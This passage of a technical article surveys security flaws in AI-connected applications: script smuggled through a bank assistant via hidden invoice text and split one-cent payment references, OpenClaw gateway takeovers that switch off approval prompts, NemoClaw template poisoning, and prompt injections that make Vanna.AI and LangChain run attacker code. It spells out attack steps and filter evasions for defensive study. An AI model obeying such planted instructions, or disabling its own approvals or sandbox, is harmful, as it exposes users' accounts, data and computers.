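Cybernews recommends a strict list of permitted characters for users' messages, as well as checks on the chatbot's replies. The character filter might have stopped the prompt used on Lena, which included HTML for the image. It would have let through the request to New API for a script, because that request was in plain words with no markup. It might also have missed the script that DeepSeek's chatbot decoded, which was sent as a string of harmless-looking letters.

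Encoding the customer's message before it reaches the model is no more reliable. Suppose a support site rewrites `<b>hello</b>` as `&lt;b&gt;hello&lt;/b&gt;`. The model can easily turn the codes back into tags, and will probably do so if the customer asks for the answer in HTML. Encoding protects only the next program to read the text, which here is the model, and the model then writes new, unencoded text.

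For the same reason, an application can display the attacker's original words safely and still be vulnerable. Securitum's client had an editor that treated a script as plain text, but the flaw appeared when the agent produced its own version of that text for a different panel.

Hensitskyi recommends using a second model to screen messages and replies, and adding markers to the prompt to show the main model which text to treat as data. These measures may stop some attacks, but the first relies on the second model recognising an attack, and the other relies on the main model following the markers. Hensitskyi also recommends a sanitiser for the replies and a strict CSP, neither of which relies on a model. Quarkslab likewise told its customer that the most important repair was to validate and encode every response from the model.

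### Checking at each point of display

A developer could clean each reply once, before saving it, which is one of Cybernews's recommendations. This helps protect users if someone forgets to clean the reply on a page that displays it. But a saved reply may later appear in a chat window, support console, email or PDF, and HTML codes added during cleaning would show up as stray characters in a plain-text email.

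Cleaning text before storage also doesn't fix text that the application has already saved. The patch lines that SentinelOne reproduces encode the model's reply when Discourse creates the message for the staff, so on their own they would not change messages already in the queue. SentinelOne advises administrators to search for script in the stored reasons.

Developers can miss one display while securing another, as Discourse's history shows. The project disclosed CVE-2026-27570 on the same day as the review queue flaw. According to OSV's *Discourse Vulnerable to Stored XSS via Shared AI Conversation Onebox* (2026), the preview box for a link to a shared AI conversation inserted the conversation's title into the page as unsanitised HTML. An earlier flaw in the same kind of preview box, described in NVD's *CVE-2024-54142 Detail*, let HTML from the conversation itself leak into the forum.

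The testing company Escape found the same stored XSS in customer chats at two unrelated companies, a few weeks apart. In both, the model wrote Markdown and the page converted it to HTML. The conversion library treats raw HTML as text by default, but the developers had added a plugin that turns it into live markup, and no sanitiser ran afterwards. Escape advises most teams to remove the plugin, since tables, links and code blocks work without it. The company sells tests for such flaws, so it has an interest in making them sound common, but developers can check its technical explanation against their own code.

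Teams that need raw HTML have to put the sanitiser after the plugin, because before that point the HTML is still plain text and the sanitiser finds no tags to remove. In the later position, however, it may strip the output of other extensions, such as those that draw diagrams or format mathematics. Escape warns that developers then tend to move the sanitiser earlier until the feature works again, which leaves the HTML unsanitised. Chat pages also display a reply piece by piece as the model writes it, so a sanitiser that waits for the finished reply may run after the browser has acted on part of it.

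Escape says that support consoles get less testing than the chat windows customers see, although the staff who use them have more access. A console can be unsafe even when the chat window is safe, and a sanitiser in the wrong place can look correct in a code review. Escape therefore recommends testing each display with a script that reveals whether it ran in the application's real origin.

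## A bank's assistant, 2026: script assembled from payment references

A bank customer's records contain text from strangers, because anyone who knows an account number can send the account a cent and a message. If the bank offers an AI assistant that reads these records, the message can reach the model without the customer uploading anything. *Banking AI XSS*, a report published on 10 August 2026 by the security company Positive Security, describes XSS in such an assistant. The researchers got script to run in a banking session using hidden text in an invoice. They also did so using two payment references, though this depended partly on the user's own prompt.

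### From a payee's name to a running script

The assistant belonged to the researchers' own business bank, which they do not name. It could look up customer data and carry out tasks such as adding a beneficiary (a saved payment recipient). One researcher opened it to find a transaction, then asked it to add a beneficiary called "foobar" and another whose name was an HTML image tag. The page rendered the second name as HTML.

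A sanitiser could still have removed any script, so the researcher tested this by adding an event handler, an attribute that makes the browser run script when something happens to an element, such as a click. The event was made up, so the test was harmless. A strict sanitiser would have removed the attribute, but it remained.

The researcher then tried the best-known XSS test string, which relies on an image failing to load, as the prompt for Lenovo's chatbot did. This time the assistant returned an error, and Positive Security could tell only that "something" had blocked the request. Within two minutes, the researcher had found a less common event on a public cheat sheet and used it to make a pop-up appear.

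After showing that they could open a pop-up, the researchers wrote a script that downloaded more code from an outside server and ran it inside the banking page. That code requested the customer's email address from the bank's API, the interface through which the page gets data, and sent it out of the page. The request carried the customer's login, so the bank's servers accepted it. The script took only an email address, but nothing in the page would have stopped it from making other requests in the customer's name.

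During later tests, the assistant automatically forwarded one conversation to a human agent. If the agent's screen also displayed replies as HTML, the script could have run there too, as at Lenovo. The researchers did not test this.

### Hidden text in an invoice

So far the researchers had attacked only their own account, which made the flaw mostly self-XSS. They needed a way to get their text into another customer's conversation without persuading that customer to paste it.

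Businesses often receive invoices from outsiders, and the bank's assistant could read a PDF and add the payee. The researchers made a PDF that contained extra white text on a white background. A person sees empty space, but software that extracts words from a PDF generally ignores their colour, so the model received the hidden text too. When the user uploaded the file and asked the assistant to add the payee in it, the script ran.

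The script could run only if the assistant repeated the beneficiary's strange name in its reply. The hidden text therefore asked for the full name, saying that it was unusual and that the sender wanted to verify it. A blunt order addressed to the AI agent was more likely to trigger the bank's safeguards. Any filter that looks for suspicious wording would have difficulty catching the request for verification, since a real supplier might well ask a customer to double-check an unusual name.

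Unlike Rehberger's test file for DeepSeek, the invoice is also something the victim has a good reason to upload. The author of an invoice is nearly always an outsider. The attack still works only if the customer uses the assistant instead of typing in the payee by hand.

### Two transfers of one cent

An attacker who uses a bank transfer does not need the victim to handle a file, because the bank itself adds the payment reference to the account's history. But payment references are a poor place to put script. For euro transfers in the Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA), the European Payments Council's *SEPA Credit Transfer Scheme Customer-to-PSP Implementation Guidelines* (2024), which took effect in October 2025, allow one free-text reference of up to 140 characters per transfer. Banks must support unaccented Latin letters, digits, the space and ten punctuation marks, including parentheses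 but not angle brackets, double quotation marks or the equals sign. References also may not contain a double slash, which web addresses normally include.

Banks can agree among themselves to accept more characters, but according to Positive Security, even the extended set would not help an attacker because the payment message encodes angle brackets before they reach the reference.

The character set is a compatibility rule. The European Payments Council explains that it cannot require every bank to support every character in use across the area. The rule also happens to protect web pages, because an attacker without angle brackets could not write a tag even if a conventional banking page displayed references without encoding them. The 140-character limit is a weaker obstacle, since a short script can download the rest of the attack from elsewhere.

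The assistant removed both obstacles because a model can join and decode text. Suppose one reference contains `(open)b(close)hel` and another contains `lo(open)/b(close)`. Both use only permitted characters, and a page that lists the payments displays two meaningless strings. But if one reference also contains an instruction to join the parts and replace `(open)` and `(close)` with angle brackets, a model that follows it writes `<b>hello</b>`. The page then receives a complete pair of tags that no one could have sent through the payment system.

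Positive Security split the script across the payment references of two one-cent transfers. The first reference held the instruction and the beginning of the script, and the second held the rest. The researchers think one transfer might be enough. They publish two shorter versions, of 139 and 110 characters, but do not report sending either.

### Would an ordinary question have been enough?

In the video of this attack, the user's prompt repeated some of the instructions. The researchers were using live banking systems and their company's real account, and they were wary of sending too many odd transfers or provoking too many refusals. The demonstration proves that the pieces could pass through the payment system and that the assistant could assemble them into script that ran on the bank's page. The researchers' summary also states that a customer can trigger the script by asking the assistant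 to "list this month's transactions". The demonstration does not prove this, because an ordinary customer would not type instructions for decoding an attack.

An earlier test at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, makes the unproved step plausible. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a single two-cent transfer to a customer, with instructions for the model in the transfer's description. When the user asked a routine question about recent transactions, the assistant replied with a false request to log in again, which appeared to come from the bank. The sender's text was enough to steer the reply in this controlled demonstration, but this does not show that the other bank's assistant would have decoded a script, since the applications differ and decoding is a more conspicuous task.

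Bunq's assistant had guardrails, but the description looked like ordinary transaction data when a filter checked it on its own. Encoding the output would not have helped either, because the attack, like ChatGPhish, used no script.

Vissers and Van hamme discussed several other remedies with Bunq, including withholding transaction text that a task does not need and restricting links in replies. They and the bank then confirmed that the measures Bunq chose had worked. Their company, Blue41, also advises banks not to let assistants freely request passwords or start sensitive operations, and to monitor what assistants do. Blue41 sells such monitoring, but withholding text requires little of a bank. An assistant needs dates, names and amounts to list a month's payments, but not the references. It does need the reference when a customer asks what a payment was for, so this measure reduces the exposure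 but does not eliminate it.

### Recognising attacks or encoding everything

The filter that stopped the familiar test string seems to have been a denylist, which rejects known bad text and allows the rest. MITRE's *CWE-692*, catalogued since 2008, describes the same failure in ordinary websites. Browsers differ so much in how they read web pages that no denylist can cover every variation. MITRE's examples include products that removed the script tag but not other ways to run script.

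A bank that adds a model must also decide where to put the filter. In the transfer attack, the customer's message need not contain any markup, and the references contain only permitted characters. The bank can't reject references just for looking odd, because many legitimate ones do. The European Payments Council's example combines a shop's name, its street address, a date and time, a purchase number and "Merry Christmas", mostly separated by slashes. The markup first appears in the model's reply, so a filter there can inspect it, but must still recognise every form of script that a browser might run.

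Encoding works without recognising an attack, so both the familiar event handler and the obscure one would have appeared as text. But the application's own code has to do the encoding. Before the bank fixed the flaw, the researchers' tags sometimes came back encoded and sometimes live. Longer scripts were encoded more often, and the result also seemed to depend on how the text began. This suggests that the model was doing the encoding, rather than a fixed step in the page's code. An attacker can keep trying until the model leaves a tag unencoded.

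The filter may still be somewhat useful as an alarm. A customer who tries to add a beneficiary with script in its name is probably testing the assistant, and the bank could respond to the blocked request by looking for the ones that got through.

### What a Content Security Policy would have blocked

According to Positive Security, no Content Security Policy (CSP) on the bank's page stopped any step of the attack. The W3C draft standard *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026) lets developers control inline script (script written directly into the page, including event handlers), the conversion of text into code, and the resources that a page may fetch. The tutorial *Content Security Policy (CSP) explained* describes a rule, `connect-src`, that covers the kind of background request this script used to contact other servers.

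The table applies these controls to the attack. The second column assumes a strict policy, and the third covers multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires further proof of identity, such as approval on a phone.

| Step | Strict CSP | MFA |
|---|---|---|
| The event handler starts the script | Blocks it as inline script | No effect, as the customer has already logged in |
| The script downloads more code | Blocks contact with an unapproved server | No effect |
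| The page runs the downloaded text | Blocks the conversion of text into code | No effect |
| The script requests the email address | Allows it, because the page needs the bank's API | Did not prevent it |
| The script sends the address out | Blocks contact with an unapproved server | No effect |
| The script orders a payment (not attempted) | Allows it if the page normally makes payments | May require the customer's approval |

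A strict CSP would have stopped this attack at the first step. If an attacker got past that step, the policy would help much less, because a script already running in the page can use the bank's API as the page does. The script might also leak data by sending the browser to a new address, much as the script in New API's playground sent its user to Google. W3C describes CSP as defence in depth and "not a replacement for careful input validation and output encoding".

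Many sites have a policy that would not have helped. HTTP Archive's *Security*, a chapter in an annual survey of the web, found a CSP on 21.9% of sites in 2025, up from 18.5% a year earlier. But about 92% of the policies with rules for scripts included the setting that permits inline script. Browsers ignore that setting in some stricter policies, so the true share of weak policies is somewhat lower. Report URI (2026), a company that sells CSP tools, found the same setting in 46.8% of 170,057 policies. This figure may be lower because Report URI counted all policies, including many that have no rules for scripts and only force encrypted connections or stop other sites from embedding the page.

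Payment companies can enforce a Content Security Policy (CSP). Report URI's *Client-Side Security Reporting* lists PayPal, American Express and Adyen among those that do. It also credits Google's move to CSP for a fall in XSS's share of Google's bug bounty payments, from 30% in 2018 to 4.1% in 2023, though a change over five years may well have other causes.

### What multi-factor authentication still protected

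Positive Security mentions MFA in a single line, as the only additional barrier to emptying the account. The researchers did not try to make a payment, so we don't know how well MFA would have prevented one. MFA did not protect the customer's data, since the script obtained the email address from a session that was already open.

If the bank asks for MFA approval of every payment, a script should not be able to order one silently. But the script can change what the customer sees in the browser, so it might wait for the customer to make a real payment and then substitute another payee. The approval request would protect the customer only if the phone displayed the true payee and amount, and the customer read them.

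### "Scoped only to your user"

Positive Security emailed the bank's security address on 13 July 2026, got no reply, and followed up on 15 July at 13:57. The bank acknowledged the report nine minutes later and wrote at 16:34 that the issue "should be fixed". The researchers had run a quick retest by 17:15, and the assistant's replies now always seemed to arrive encoded.

The bank had at first classed the flaw as "scoped only to your user", meaning that an attacker could not use it against other customers or the bank's staff. That would have fit the first pop-up, but it was wrong once a stranger's invoice could deliver the script. Positive Security explained further and cleared up the misunderstanding.

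The mistake is easy to make because bug bounty programmes usually reject self-XSS. HackerOne's *Core Ineligible Findings*, the bug bounty company's default list of exclusions, makes an exception if the flaw "can be used to attack a different account". A reviewer can often check this for an ordinary web form by finding out who fills it in. Checking an assistant requires knowing every source that the model reads, and a list of transactions may not look like a way for strangers to send HTML. HackerOne also normally rejects opinions about a site's CSP and reports of missing HttpOnly flags on cookies, so outsiders have little incentive to report weak secondary defences that make an XSS flaw more damaging.

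A low rating is sometimes right. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that researchers at Pen Test Partners had injected HTML into replies from the train operator Eurostar's chatbot. The chatbot had no connection to sensitive customer data, but Pen Test Partners warned that such flaws could become more serious if Eurostar later let it handle bookings or account access. Eurostar could add these functions without changing the code that displays the replies, so a flaw that reviewers had correctly dismissed could become dangerous when another team connected new data.

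## OpenClaw, 2026: a web page takes over an agent on the user's computer

The scripts at Lenovo and the bank ran inside a browser, so an attacker would have needed something more, such as a second flaw, to reach the victim's computer. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers, already has that access. It can read users' messages and run shell commands, and users direct it through a web page or their usual chat apps. It first appeared in November 2025 and had more than 149,000 stars on GitHub by early February 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026).

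depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), published on 1 February, describes how a visit to one malicious web page could give an attacker control of both the agent and the computer. Mav Levin, a researcher at the security company, built the attack from two flaws. One came from the company's automated code analysis, and Levin found the other. The vulnerability has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. OpenClaw had fixed it in version 2026.1.29, released on 30 January.

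### A server that only the user's computer can reach

OpenClaw's central program is the gateway, a server that stores the settings, checks who is connecting and sends commands to the agent's tools. The user manages it through a web page, the Control UI. The page and the gateway communicate over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so either side can send messages at any time. According to SonicWall's *From Token Theft to Full System Takeover*, the page logs in to the gateway with a token or password from the browser's local storage, where DeepSeek's chat page also kept its token.

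By default, the gateway listens only on the loopback address, 127.0.0.1 (localhost), which a computer uses to contact itself. Other computers cannot connect to this address, but the user's browser is on the same computer and runs script from every site the user visits.

Browsers stop a script from reading another origin's response to an ordinary web request unless that origin permits it, but they don't apply this rule to WebSockets. Any page may try to open a WebSocket to any server, and the browser adds an Origin header identifying the page's site. The server has to check this header and refuse connections from unknown sites. If it doesn't, a malicious page can connect through the visitor's browser, which is called cross-site WebSocket hijacking. *Exploring the Attack Surface of WebSocket* (2021) classes this attack as a type of cross-site request forgery (CSRF). It is more useful to an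 attacker than most CSRF because the malicious page can also read the replies.

### From a link to a command

The Control UI read the gateway's address from the `gatewayUrl` parameter in its own link. It saved the address without checking it, connected immediately and sent the token. If the link contained the address of an attacker's server, the token went there.

The attacker's page only had to open the Control UI in a background window, using a link that contained the attacker's address, and the Control UI sent the token to that address. The page didn't need to read the Control UI's local storage, which the browser would have blocked. As depthfirst points out, saving an address, connecting to it and sending a token are each safe in isolation.

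An attacker with the token could log in directly if the gateway was reachable from the internet. OpenClaw is designed to run locally, but Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) counted more than 21,000 exposed installations on 31 January. If the gateway listened only on loopback, the attacker could not connect from outside, even with a valid token.

Levin got around this with the second flaw: the gateway did not check the Origin header. The malicious page was still open in the victim's browser, so its script could open a WebSocket to the local gateway and log in with the stolen token.

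The maintainers' advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), explains that loopback gave no protection because "the victim's browser acts as the bridge". It names the unchecked address and the automatic connection as the root cause, and does not mention the missing origin check. But the attack used two connections, an outgoing one through which the Control UI leaked the token and a local one through which the malicious page then used it. The first fix dealt only with the outgoing connection.

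OpenClaw had two protections that might have stopped the attacker from running commands. By default it asked the user before running a dangerous command, and users could make it run shell commands in a container, a kind of sandbox. But the gateway's interface controlled both, and the stolen token carried administrator rights and the right to manage approvals. Levin's script sent one message to turn off the approval prompts and another to make commands run directly on the computer. It then ran a harmless command that wrote a word to a temporary file. All this took milliseconds, and the victim did not have to type or approve anything.

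### The attack did not need the model

The attacker's script ran on the attacker's own page and never had the Control UI's origin, so this was not XSS. Encoding everything the Control UI displayed would not have stopped the attack. A CSP listing the gateways the Control UI was allowed to contact could have stopped the leak, because CSP's connection rules also cover WebSockets.

The vulnerability databases don't class the flaw as XSS either. NVD's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026) lists it under CWE-669, the incorrect transfer of a resource between areas with different levels of trust. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) uses the closely related CWE-668.

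The script sent its command straight to the gateway. The model never received any text from the attacker, so this was not prompt injection either, and even a model that recognised every malicious instruction would not have stopped the attack. Levin told The Hacker News that OpenClaw's sandbox and guardrails "were designed to contain malicious actions of an LLM", and that users might wrongly expect them to limit this attack.

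MITRE's report on OpenClaw (2026) includes Levin's attack, but its table of techniques describes malicious links as taking effect when the AI agent opens them. In Levin's attack, the user's browser opened the link, and the agent could have been idle.

The same report covers an attack that did depend on deceiving the model. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer put instructions in a web page, and when OpenClaw read the page, the model called a tool that ran their script. The script added lasting instructions to the agent's future prompts, which let an attacker send it more commands. An approval prompt is a sensible defence against this attack, provided the model cannot turn it off.

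### Why a browser flaw gave control of the computer

An attacker's script could use the bank's interface to read data and perhaps order payments. OpenClaw's interface includes a shell, so whoever controls the gateway can run programs with the agent's access to the computer. *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, a 2026 survey, attributes the risk to token theft and to the "close coupling between gateway authentication and execution control." Because of this coupling, a leaked token was enough for RCE.

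An attacker could have used the access to install remote-access code such as a backdoor. The last step of Levin's demonstration only wrote a word to a file, but it could have run an installer just as easily. Malicious OpenClaw add-ons can also introduce backdoors, but only if the user installs them.

depthfirst advises users to upgrade and to replace any token that may have leaked. This would shut out an attacker who had only the token, but it would not remove a backdoor or make copied passwords useless. If an attacker might have run commands, the user has to examine the computer too, and replace any other passwords and keys the agent could read.

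### MCP Inspector: no token to steal

A similar flaw had already appeared in Anthropic's MCP Inspector, which developers use to test Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. MCP is a standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data, and these servers provide the connections. Lumelsky (2025), in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, described how a web page could make the Inspector run commands on the developer's computer. The flaw, CVE-2025-49596, has a severity score of 9.4.

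The Inspector consists of a web page and a local proxy, a program that passes messages between that page and the MCP server under test. The proxy can start the server as a program on the developer's computer, so it accepts requests that contain a command to run. Before version 0.14.1 it did not check who had sent the request, so an attacker needed only a single request and did not have to steal a token, change any settings or read a reply. A web page could send that request, because browsers often send requests to another origin even when they will not let the page's script read the response.

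Lumelsky's page sent its request to 0.0.0.0, an address that some browsers failed to block even though it led to programs on the user's own computer. The attack worked even if the proxy listened only on localhost, as heise's *AI developer tool MCP Inspector* also reports. In the published demonstration, the command only created an empty file, but Lumelsky warns that an attacker could open a reverse shell in the same way.

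Another researcher had reported the flaw to Anthropic on 26 March 2025, three weeks before Lumelsky's company, Oligo Security, did. Anthropic's fix made the proxy require a random session token and check where requests came from. The model mattered even less here than in OpenClaw, since a developer can test an MCP server without connecting a model to it.

### A second takeover of OpenClaw

On 26 February 2026, less than a month after OpenClaw fixed the token leak, the security company Oasis Security published *OpenClaw Vulnerability*, which describes another way for a web page to take over the agent. The attack, often called ClawJacked, targeted users who protected the gateway with a password. A script on the malicious page opened a WebSocket to the local gateway and guessed hundreds of passwords per second. The gateway normally limited failed attempts, but not for connections from the same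 computer. It also approved new devices from that computer without asking the user. The researchers logged in with full rights and exchanged messages with the agent.

An attacker in this position could tell the agent to search the user's work chats for keys to other services, and the agent would treat this as a request from its owner. OpenClaw released a fix within 24 hours, in version 2026.2.25.

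GitLab's *CVE-2026-32025* (2026) calls the OpenClaw flaw "serious, but conditional", because the user had to open a malicious page and the attacker had to guess the password. This is more accurate than Oasis Security's claim that any website could "silently take full control" of an agent. A script can try a list of common passwords in under a second, but it has no realistic chance of guessing a long random token.

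Some later work confuses the two OpenClaw flaws. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, calls CVE-2026-25253 ClawJacked, which is the name of the other flaw, and describes it as including that flaw's missing limit on guesses. A user who relied on this description might think version 2026.1.29 had fixed both.

### What each fix would have stopped

The table compares four defences against the three attacks, each considered on its own.

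| Defence | OpenClaw's leaked token | OpenClaw's guessed password | MCP Inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation before the page uses a new gateway address | Stops the leak if the user refuses | No effect | No effect |
| Origin check by the local server | Stops the malicious page from connecting, but the token still leaks | Stops the malicious page from connecting | Stops requests from ordinary websites |
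| Long random token | No effect, because the Control UI sends it to the attacker | Makes guessing impractical | Stops requests without the token |
| Approval settings that the gateway cannot change | Keeps the prompts on, but messages remain exposed | Keeps the prompts on, but messages remain exposed | No effect, as the attack met no approval prompt |

OpenClaw's first fix, the confirmation prompt, prevents the token from leaking without the user's knowledge, but users have to recognise a bad address, and some will not know what a gateway is. The developers fixed a similar flaw elsewhere more strictly. According to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026), code that the agent's tools used would also connect to any gateway address it received and try to log in there. The fix makes that code ignore the supplied address and use the configured one, so users don't have to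 judge whether an address is safe. Doing the same in the Control UI would probably inconvenience people who use links to switch between gateways.

Later versions of OpenClaw added an origin check. SonicWall's analysis of the patch shows that the gateway rejects a connection if the Origin header is missing or invalid. The gateway accepts a connection if the page and the request both use loopback addresses, if the page's origin is on a permitted list, or if the host in the Origin header matches the host the request was addressed to. These rules would have stopped the password-guessing page, which came from an unrelated website.

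Attackers can get around the comparison of hosts with DNS rebinding. The attacker points a domain name first at their own server and then, once the victim's browser has loaded the page, at the victim's computer. Because the browser identifies an origin by its domain name rather than its IP address, it treats the local program as part of the attacker's site, and the Origin header matches the requested host. According to SonicWall's list, OpenClaw's gateway would accept such a connection, though the attacker would still need a token or password.

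*Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) used DNS rebinding against NemoClaw, NVIDIA's tool for running OpenClaw in a sandbox. NemoClaw can run a model on the user's own computer with a program named Ollama. Ollama has no authentication and normally relies on checking the origin and the requested host, but it skips the host check if it listens on more than the loopback address. NemoClaw had configured Ollama to listen more widely because the sandbox could not otherwise reach it.

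The researchers' page changed the template that Ollama uses to turn a conversation into model input. The new template added an instruction to every system message, which contains the application's own instructions, and the agent's next reply contained the researchers' marker. The attacker manipulated the model only after a web page had reached a local server without permission. The sandbox could still protect the computer's files, but the agent kept access to any code, company systems and online services that the user had connected. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) gives the patch date as 25 August and NVIDIA's severity score as 8.1.

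Authentication would have blocked the rebinding page from accessing Ollama. But a server that requires a token must also itself determine what the token permits. *ASTELD* lists another OpenClaw flaw, CVE-2026-22172, with a score of 9.9, that let a program connecting to the gateway declare its own permissions.

### Who can switch off the approvals?

OpenClaw's documentation page *Exec approvals* explains that when the agent runs a command on the computer itself, OpenClaw checks two sets of rules and follows the stricter one. One set is in OpenClaw's general settings, and the other is in a separate approvals record on that computer. This helps if an attacker can change only one set, but an attacker with Levin's stolen token could change both.

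The separation is still incomplete. OpenClaw's *Approvals* calls the record on the computer the "enforceable source of truth", but a client with administrator rights can replace that record through the gateway. OpenClaw's command-line tool normally has both administrator and approval rights, and a client with both can also answer pending approval requests. An attacker with such access might therefore start a dangerous command and then approve it, even if the settings could not be changed.

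A stronger design would let only a separate account on the computer change the approval settings, because an agent with a shell could otherwise edit them with an ordinary command. Approval should come from somewhere the gateway cannot imitate, such as a phone that displays the exact command. This would be less convenient for the owner, especially when managing the agent from another computer.

The model needs limits as well. OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* reports that before version 2026.4.20, prompt injection could make the model change the sandbox policy and other protected settings if it had access to a gateway tool meant only for the owner. The related *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr*, also from OSV, explains that the developers maintained a denylist of protected settings by hand. New settings were missing from the list, including some that affected how commands ran, so the model could change them.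 A list of the few settings the model may change would be safer, because any new setting would be protected by default.

OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, is less concerned about what a token allows. In a post on its blog, the OpenClaw project explains that the software is built for one trusted person per agent, and mocks reports that amount to "if I already have the token I can do bad things". Its impatience is understandable, since it received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026 and closed 746 of them as invalid. An owner needs to be able to change the settings, but CVE-2026-25253 gave the token to a stranger, and the damage from such a leak depends on how much one token can do.

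### Evidence of real attacks

It is unclear whether criminals have used CVE-2026-25253 against real users. CISA's assessment of 3 February, included in the GCVE (2026) record, lists only a proof of concept (a published demonstration). In its report of 9 February, MITRE uses "realized" for techniques seen in real attacks, but rates changing the agent's settings and escaping the sandbox as "demonstrated".

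Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) marks the flaw as exploited, citing the security company VulnCheck, which added it to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 19 February. Both other assessments predate that listing, so it does not contradict them. Exploit Intel's entry names no attacker, victim or incident, so it doesn't show whether someone took over a computer or only tried the attack on an exposed gateway.

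Attackers would not have needed to develop the method themselves. Exploit Intel lists four working demonstrations, including one from Ethiack, a company whose automated tester also found the flaw. GCVE's record includes an Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimate from 11 October, which gives a 24% chance of exploitation over the next 30 days. That is high for a vulnerability, but it does not show that any attacks occurred.

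Lumelsky found copies of MCP Inspector exposed to the internet that an attacker could have used without a web page. Neither Lumelsky nor heise reports that anyone did.

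## Vanna.AI and other frameworks that run code written by the model

Attacks on Vanna.AI go through the model, which writes a program that the server then runs, whereas the attacks on OpenClaw's gateway did not need the model. Vanna is an open-source Python library that lets people question a database in ordinary language, and developers can build it into a website or a Slack bot. *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024), from the software security company JFrog, describes how someone who could ask Vanna a question could run any Python code on its server. The flaw is CVE-2024-5565. It has a second number, CVE-2024-5826, because another researcher, Tong Liu, found it independently.

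### From a question to a chart

Suppose a manager asks which shop sold the most last month. Vanna asks a model to turn the question into a query in SQL, the language that databases use. Vanna then runs the query and stores the result as a table.

By default, Vanna then draws a chart. It prompts the model again, this time for Python code that uses the charting library Plotly. The second prompt contains the manager's question, the SQL query, and the names and types of the table's columns. Vanna extracts the code from the reply and passes it to `exec`, a Python function that runs a string as a program. That program has the same access to the server as Vanna.

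JFrog's researchers first told the model that its earlier instructions were a joke and that it should laugh. The model replied "Haha!", which Vanna tried to run as SQL, and the database returned a syntax error. The attacker's text had to be part of a valid query to reach the second prompt.

This is easy to arrange because an SQL query can return a fixed phrase. For example, `SELECT 'hello'` returns "hello" without reading any table. The researchers asked for a query whose fixed phrase was an instruction to begin every answer with a certain line of Python. The database treated the phrase as data. But Vanna also copied the query into the second prompt, where the model followed the instruction and put the line at the top of the chart code. When Vanna ran the code, the line listed the files in the server's current directory.

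The attacker had to be able to ask Vanna questions. The second prompt contained no rows from the table, so hiding text in a customer record would not have worked against this step. An analyst using Vanna alone on a laptop was therefore in little danger from this attack, but a company that offered it to the public was exposed.

### Why the prompt was no barrier

Vanna's second prompt instructed the model to "Respond with only Python code" and to leave out explanations. JFrog chose to have the attack add a line of Python because the model could output it without disobeying those instructions.

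A stricter instruction, such as "write only chart code", might have stopped the attack as JFrog worded it, but nothing would have forced the model to follow it. JFrog therefore advises developers not to rely on such instructions, and to check the model's output and run the code in a sandbox.

An application also cannot rely on its model to block malicious code. *Anatomy of an LLM RCE* (Reiner, 2024) describes an attack on LoLLMs, an open-source program that gave models a calculator. The calculator passed arithmetic to Python's `eval`. When Reiner submitted an expression containing malicious code, the OpenAI model behind the application did not send it to the calculator. Reiner then asked the model to help format the same expression as JSON, and it did. LoLLMs treated any correctly formatted JSON block in a reply as a request to use a tool, so it ran the code, even though the model had apparently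 only helped with formatting.

### What changed in Vanna

Vanna's maintainer responded with a *Hardening Guide*, which explains that the default settings are meant for quickly setting up a personal assistant or a trial version. For applications with other users, it recommends a login system, a database account with limited permissions, and a sandbox for the chart code. A read-only database account is sensible, but it would not have stopped JFrog's attack, because the query changed no data and the Python ran outside the database.

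The guide also describes how to remove the dangerous step. A developer can make the function that requests chart code return an empty string, so Vanna draws a standard chart using fixed rules instead. Users still get the data, but lose charts tailored to their questions.

These measures were optional, and Snyk's *Code Injection Affecting vanna package* (2024) lists no fixed version. Vanna later released a rewritten version 2.0. Its *Migration Guide* offers an adapter that keeps the old code working for developers who could not migrate immediately. In March 2026, Goku's *vanna.ai vanna 2.0.2 Remote command execution* reported that model-written chart code could still reach `exec`. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4511* (2026) places the flaw in the folder for legacy code and notes that the vendor did not respond. The owner archived the *Vanna 2.0* repository eight days after that record appeared, so a fix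 there is unlikely.

### LangChain's "sanitiser"

LangChain, a widely used framework for building LLM-based applications, had a similar design. Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, wanted to let people query its ratings in plain English. It experimented with a LangChain agent that answered questions about a table by writing Python, and hired the company Include Security to review the application.

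Consumer Reports' *Who’s Verifying the Verifier* reproduces the reviewers' findings from 2024. LangChain's Python tool ran all but the last line of the model's code with `exec`, then passed the last line to `eval` to get the answer. Before that, the code went through a function named `sanitize_input`, which the reviewers expected to reduce the risk. The function only removed the backticks that models put around code, and spaces and the word "python" from the beginning.

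LangChain's documentation accurately describes the function as a way to tidy up a reply if the model "mistakes python console as terminal". This makes the code more likely to run, not safer, but a developer who searched the program for a sanitiser would have found the function and could have assumed from its name alone that it offered protection.

The vulnerability database entry for the flaw, CVE-2023-39659, was also misleading. It recommended upgrading to version 0.0.325, but the reviewers found that the developers had labelled the affected code deprecated but moved it to a separate experimental package, where a published attack still worked. A team that checked only the version number would have thought the problem was solved. Developers had discussed restricted Python, containers and WebAssembly, but a bot closed the discussions after they became inactive.

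The move at least made the risk more visible, as LangChain warns that parts of the experimental package may be dangerous outside a sandbox. Another change, listed by GitLab under CVE-2024-38459, made developers opt in before using the Python tool. In 2024 the maintainers also removed the tool from the main community package. Yurtsev and Friis explain in *Remove Python REPL from community* that this was done to satisfy security policies against any use of `exec`, and that the tool's behaviour was "not a bug in the code or an actual security risk".

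They have a point about the tool on its own, since a Python tool is supposed to run Python. But LangChain also supplied agents that connected the tool to users' questions, which let a stranger influence what code ran. LangChain's *tools*, a reference page for version 0.3.5rc1 of the experimental package, still lists both the tool and `sanitize_input`. Consumer Reports reconsidered whether it needed a Python interpreter and began trying other approaches.

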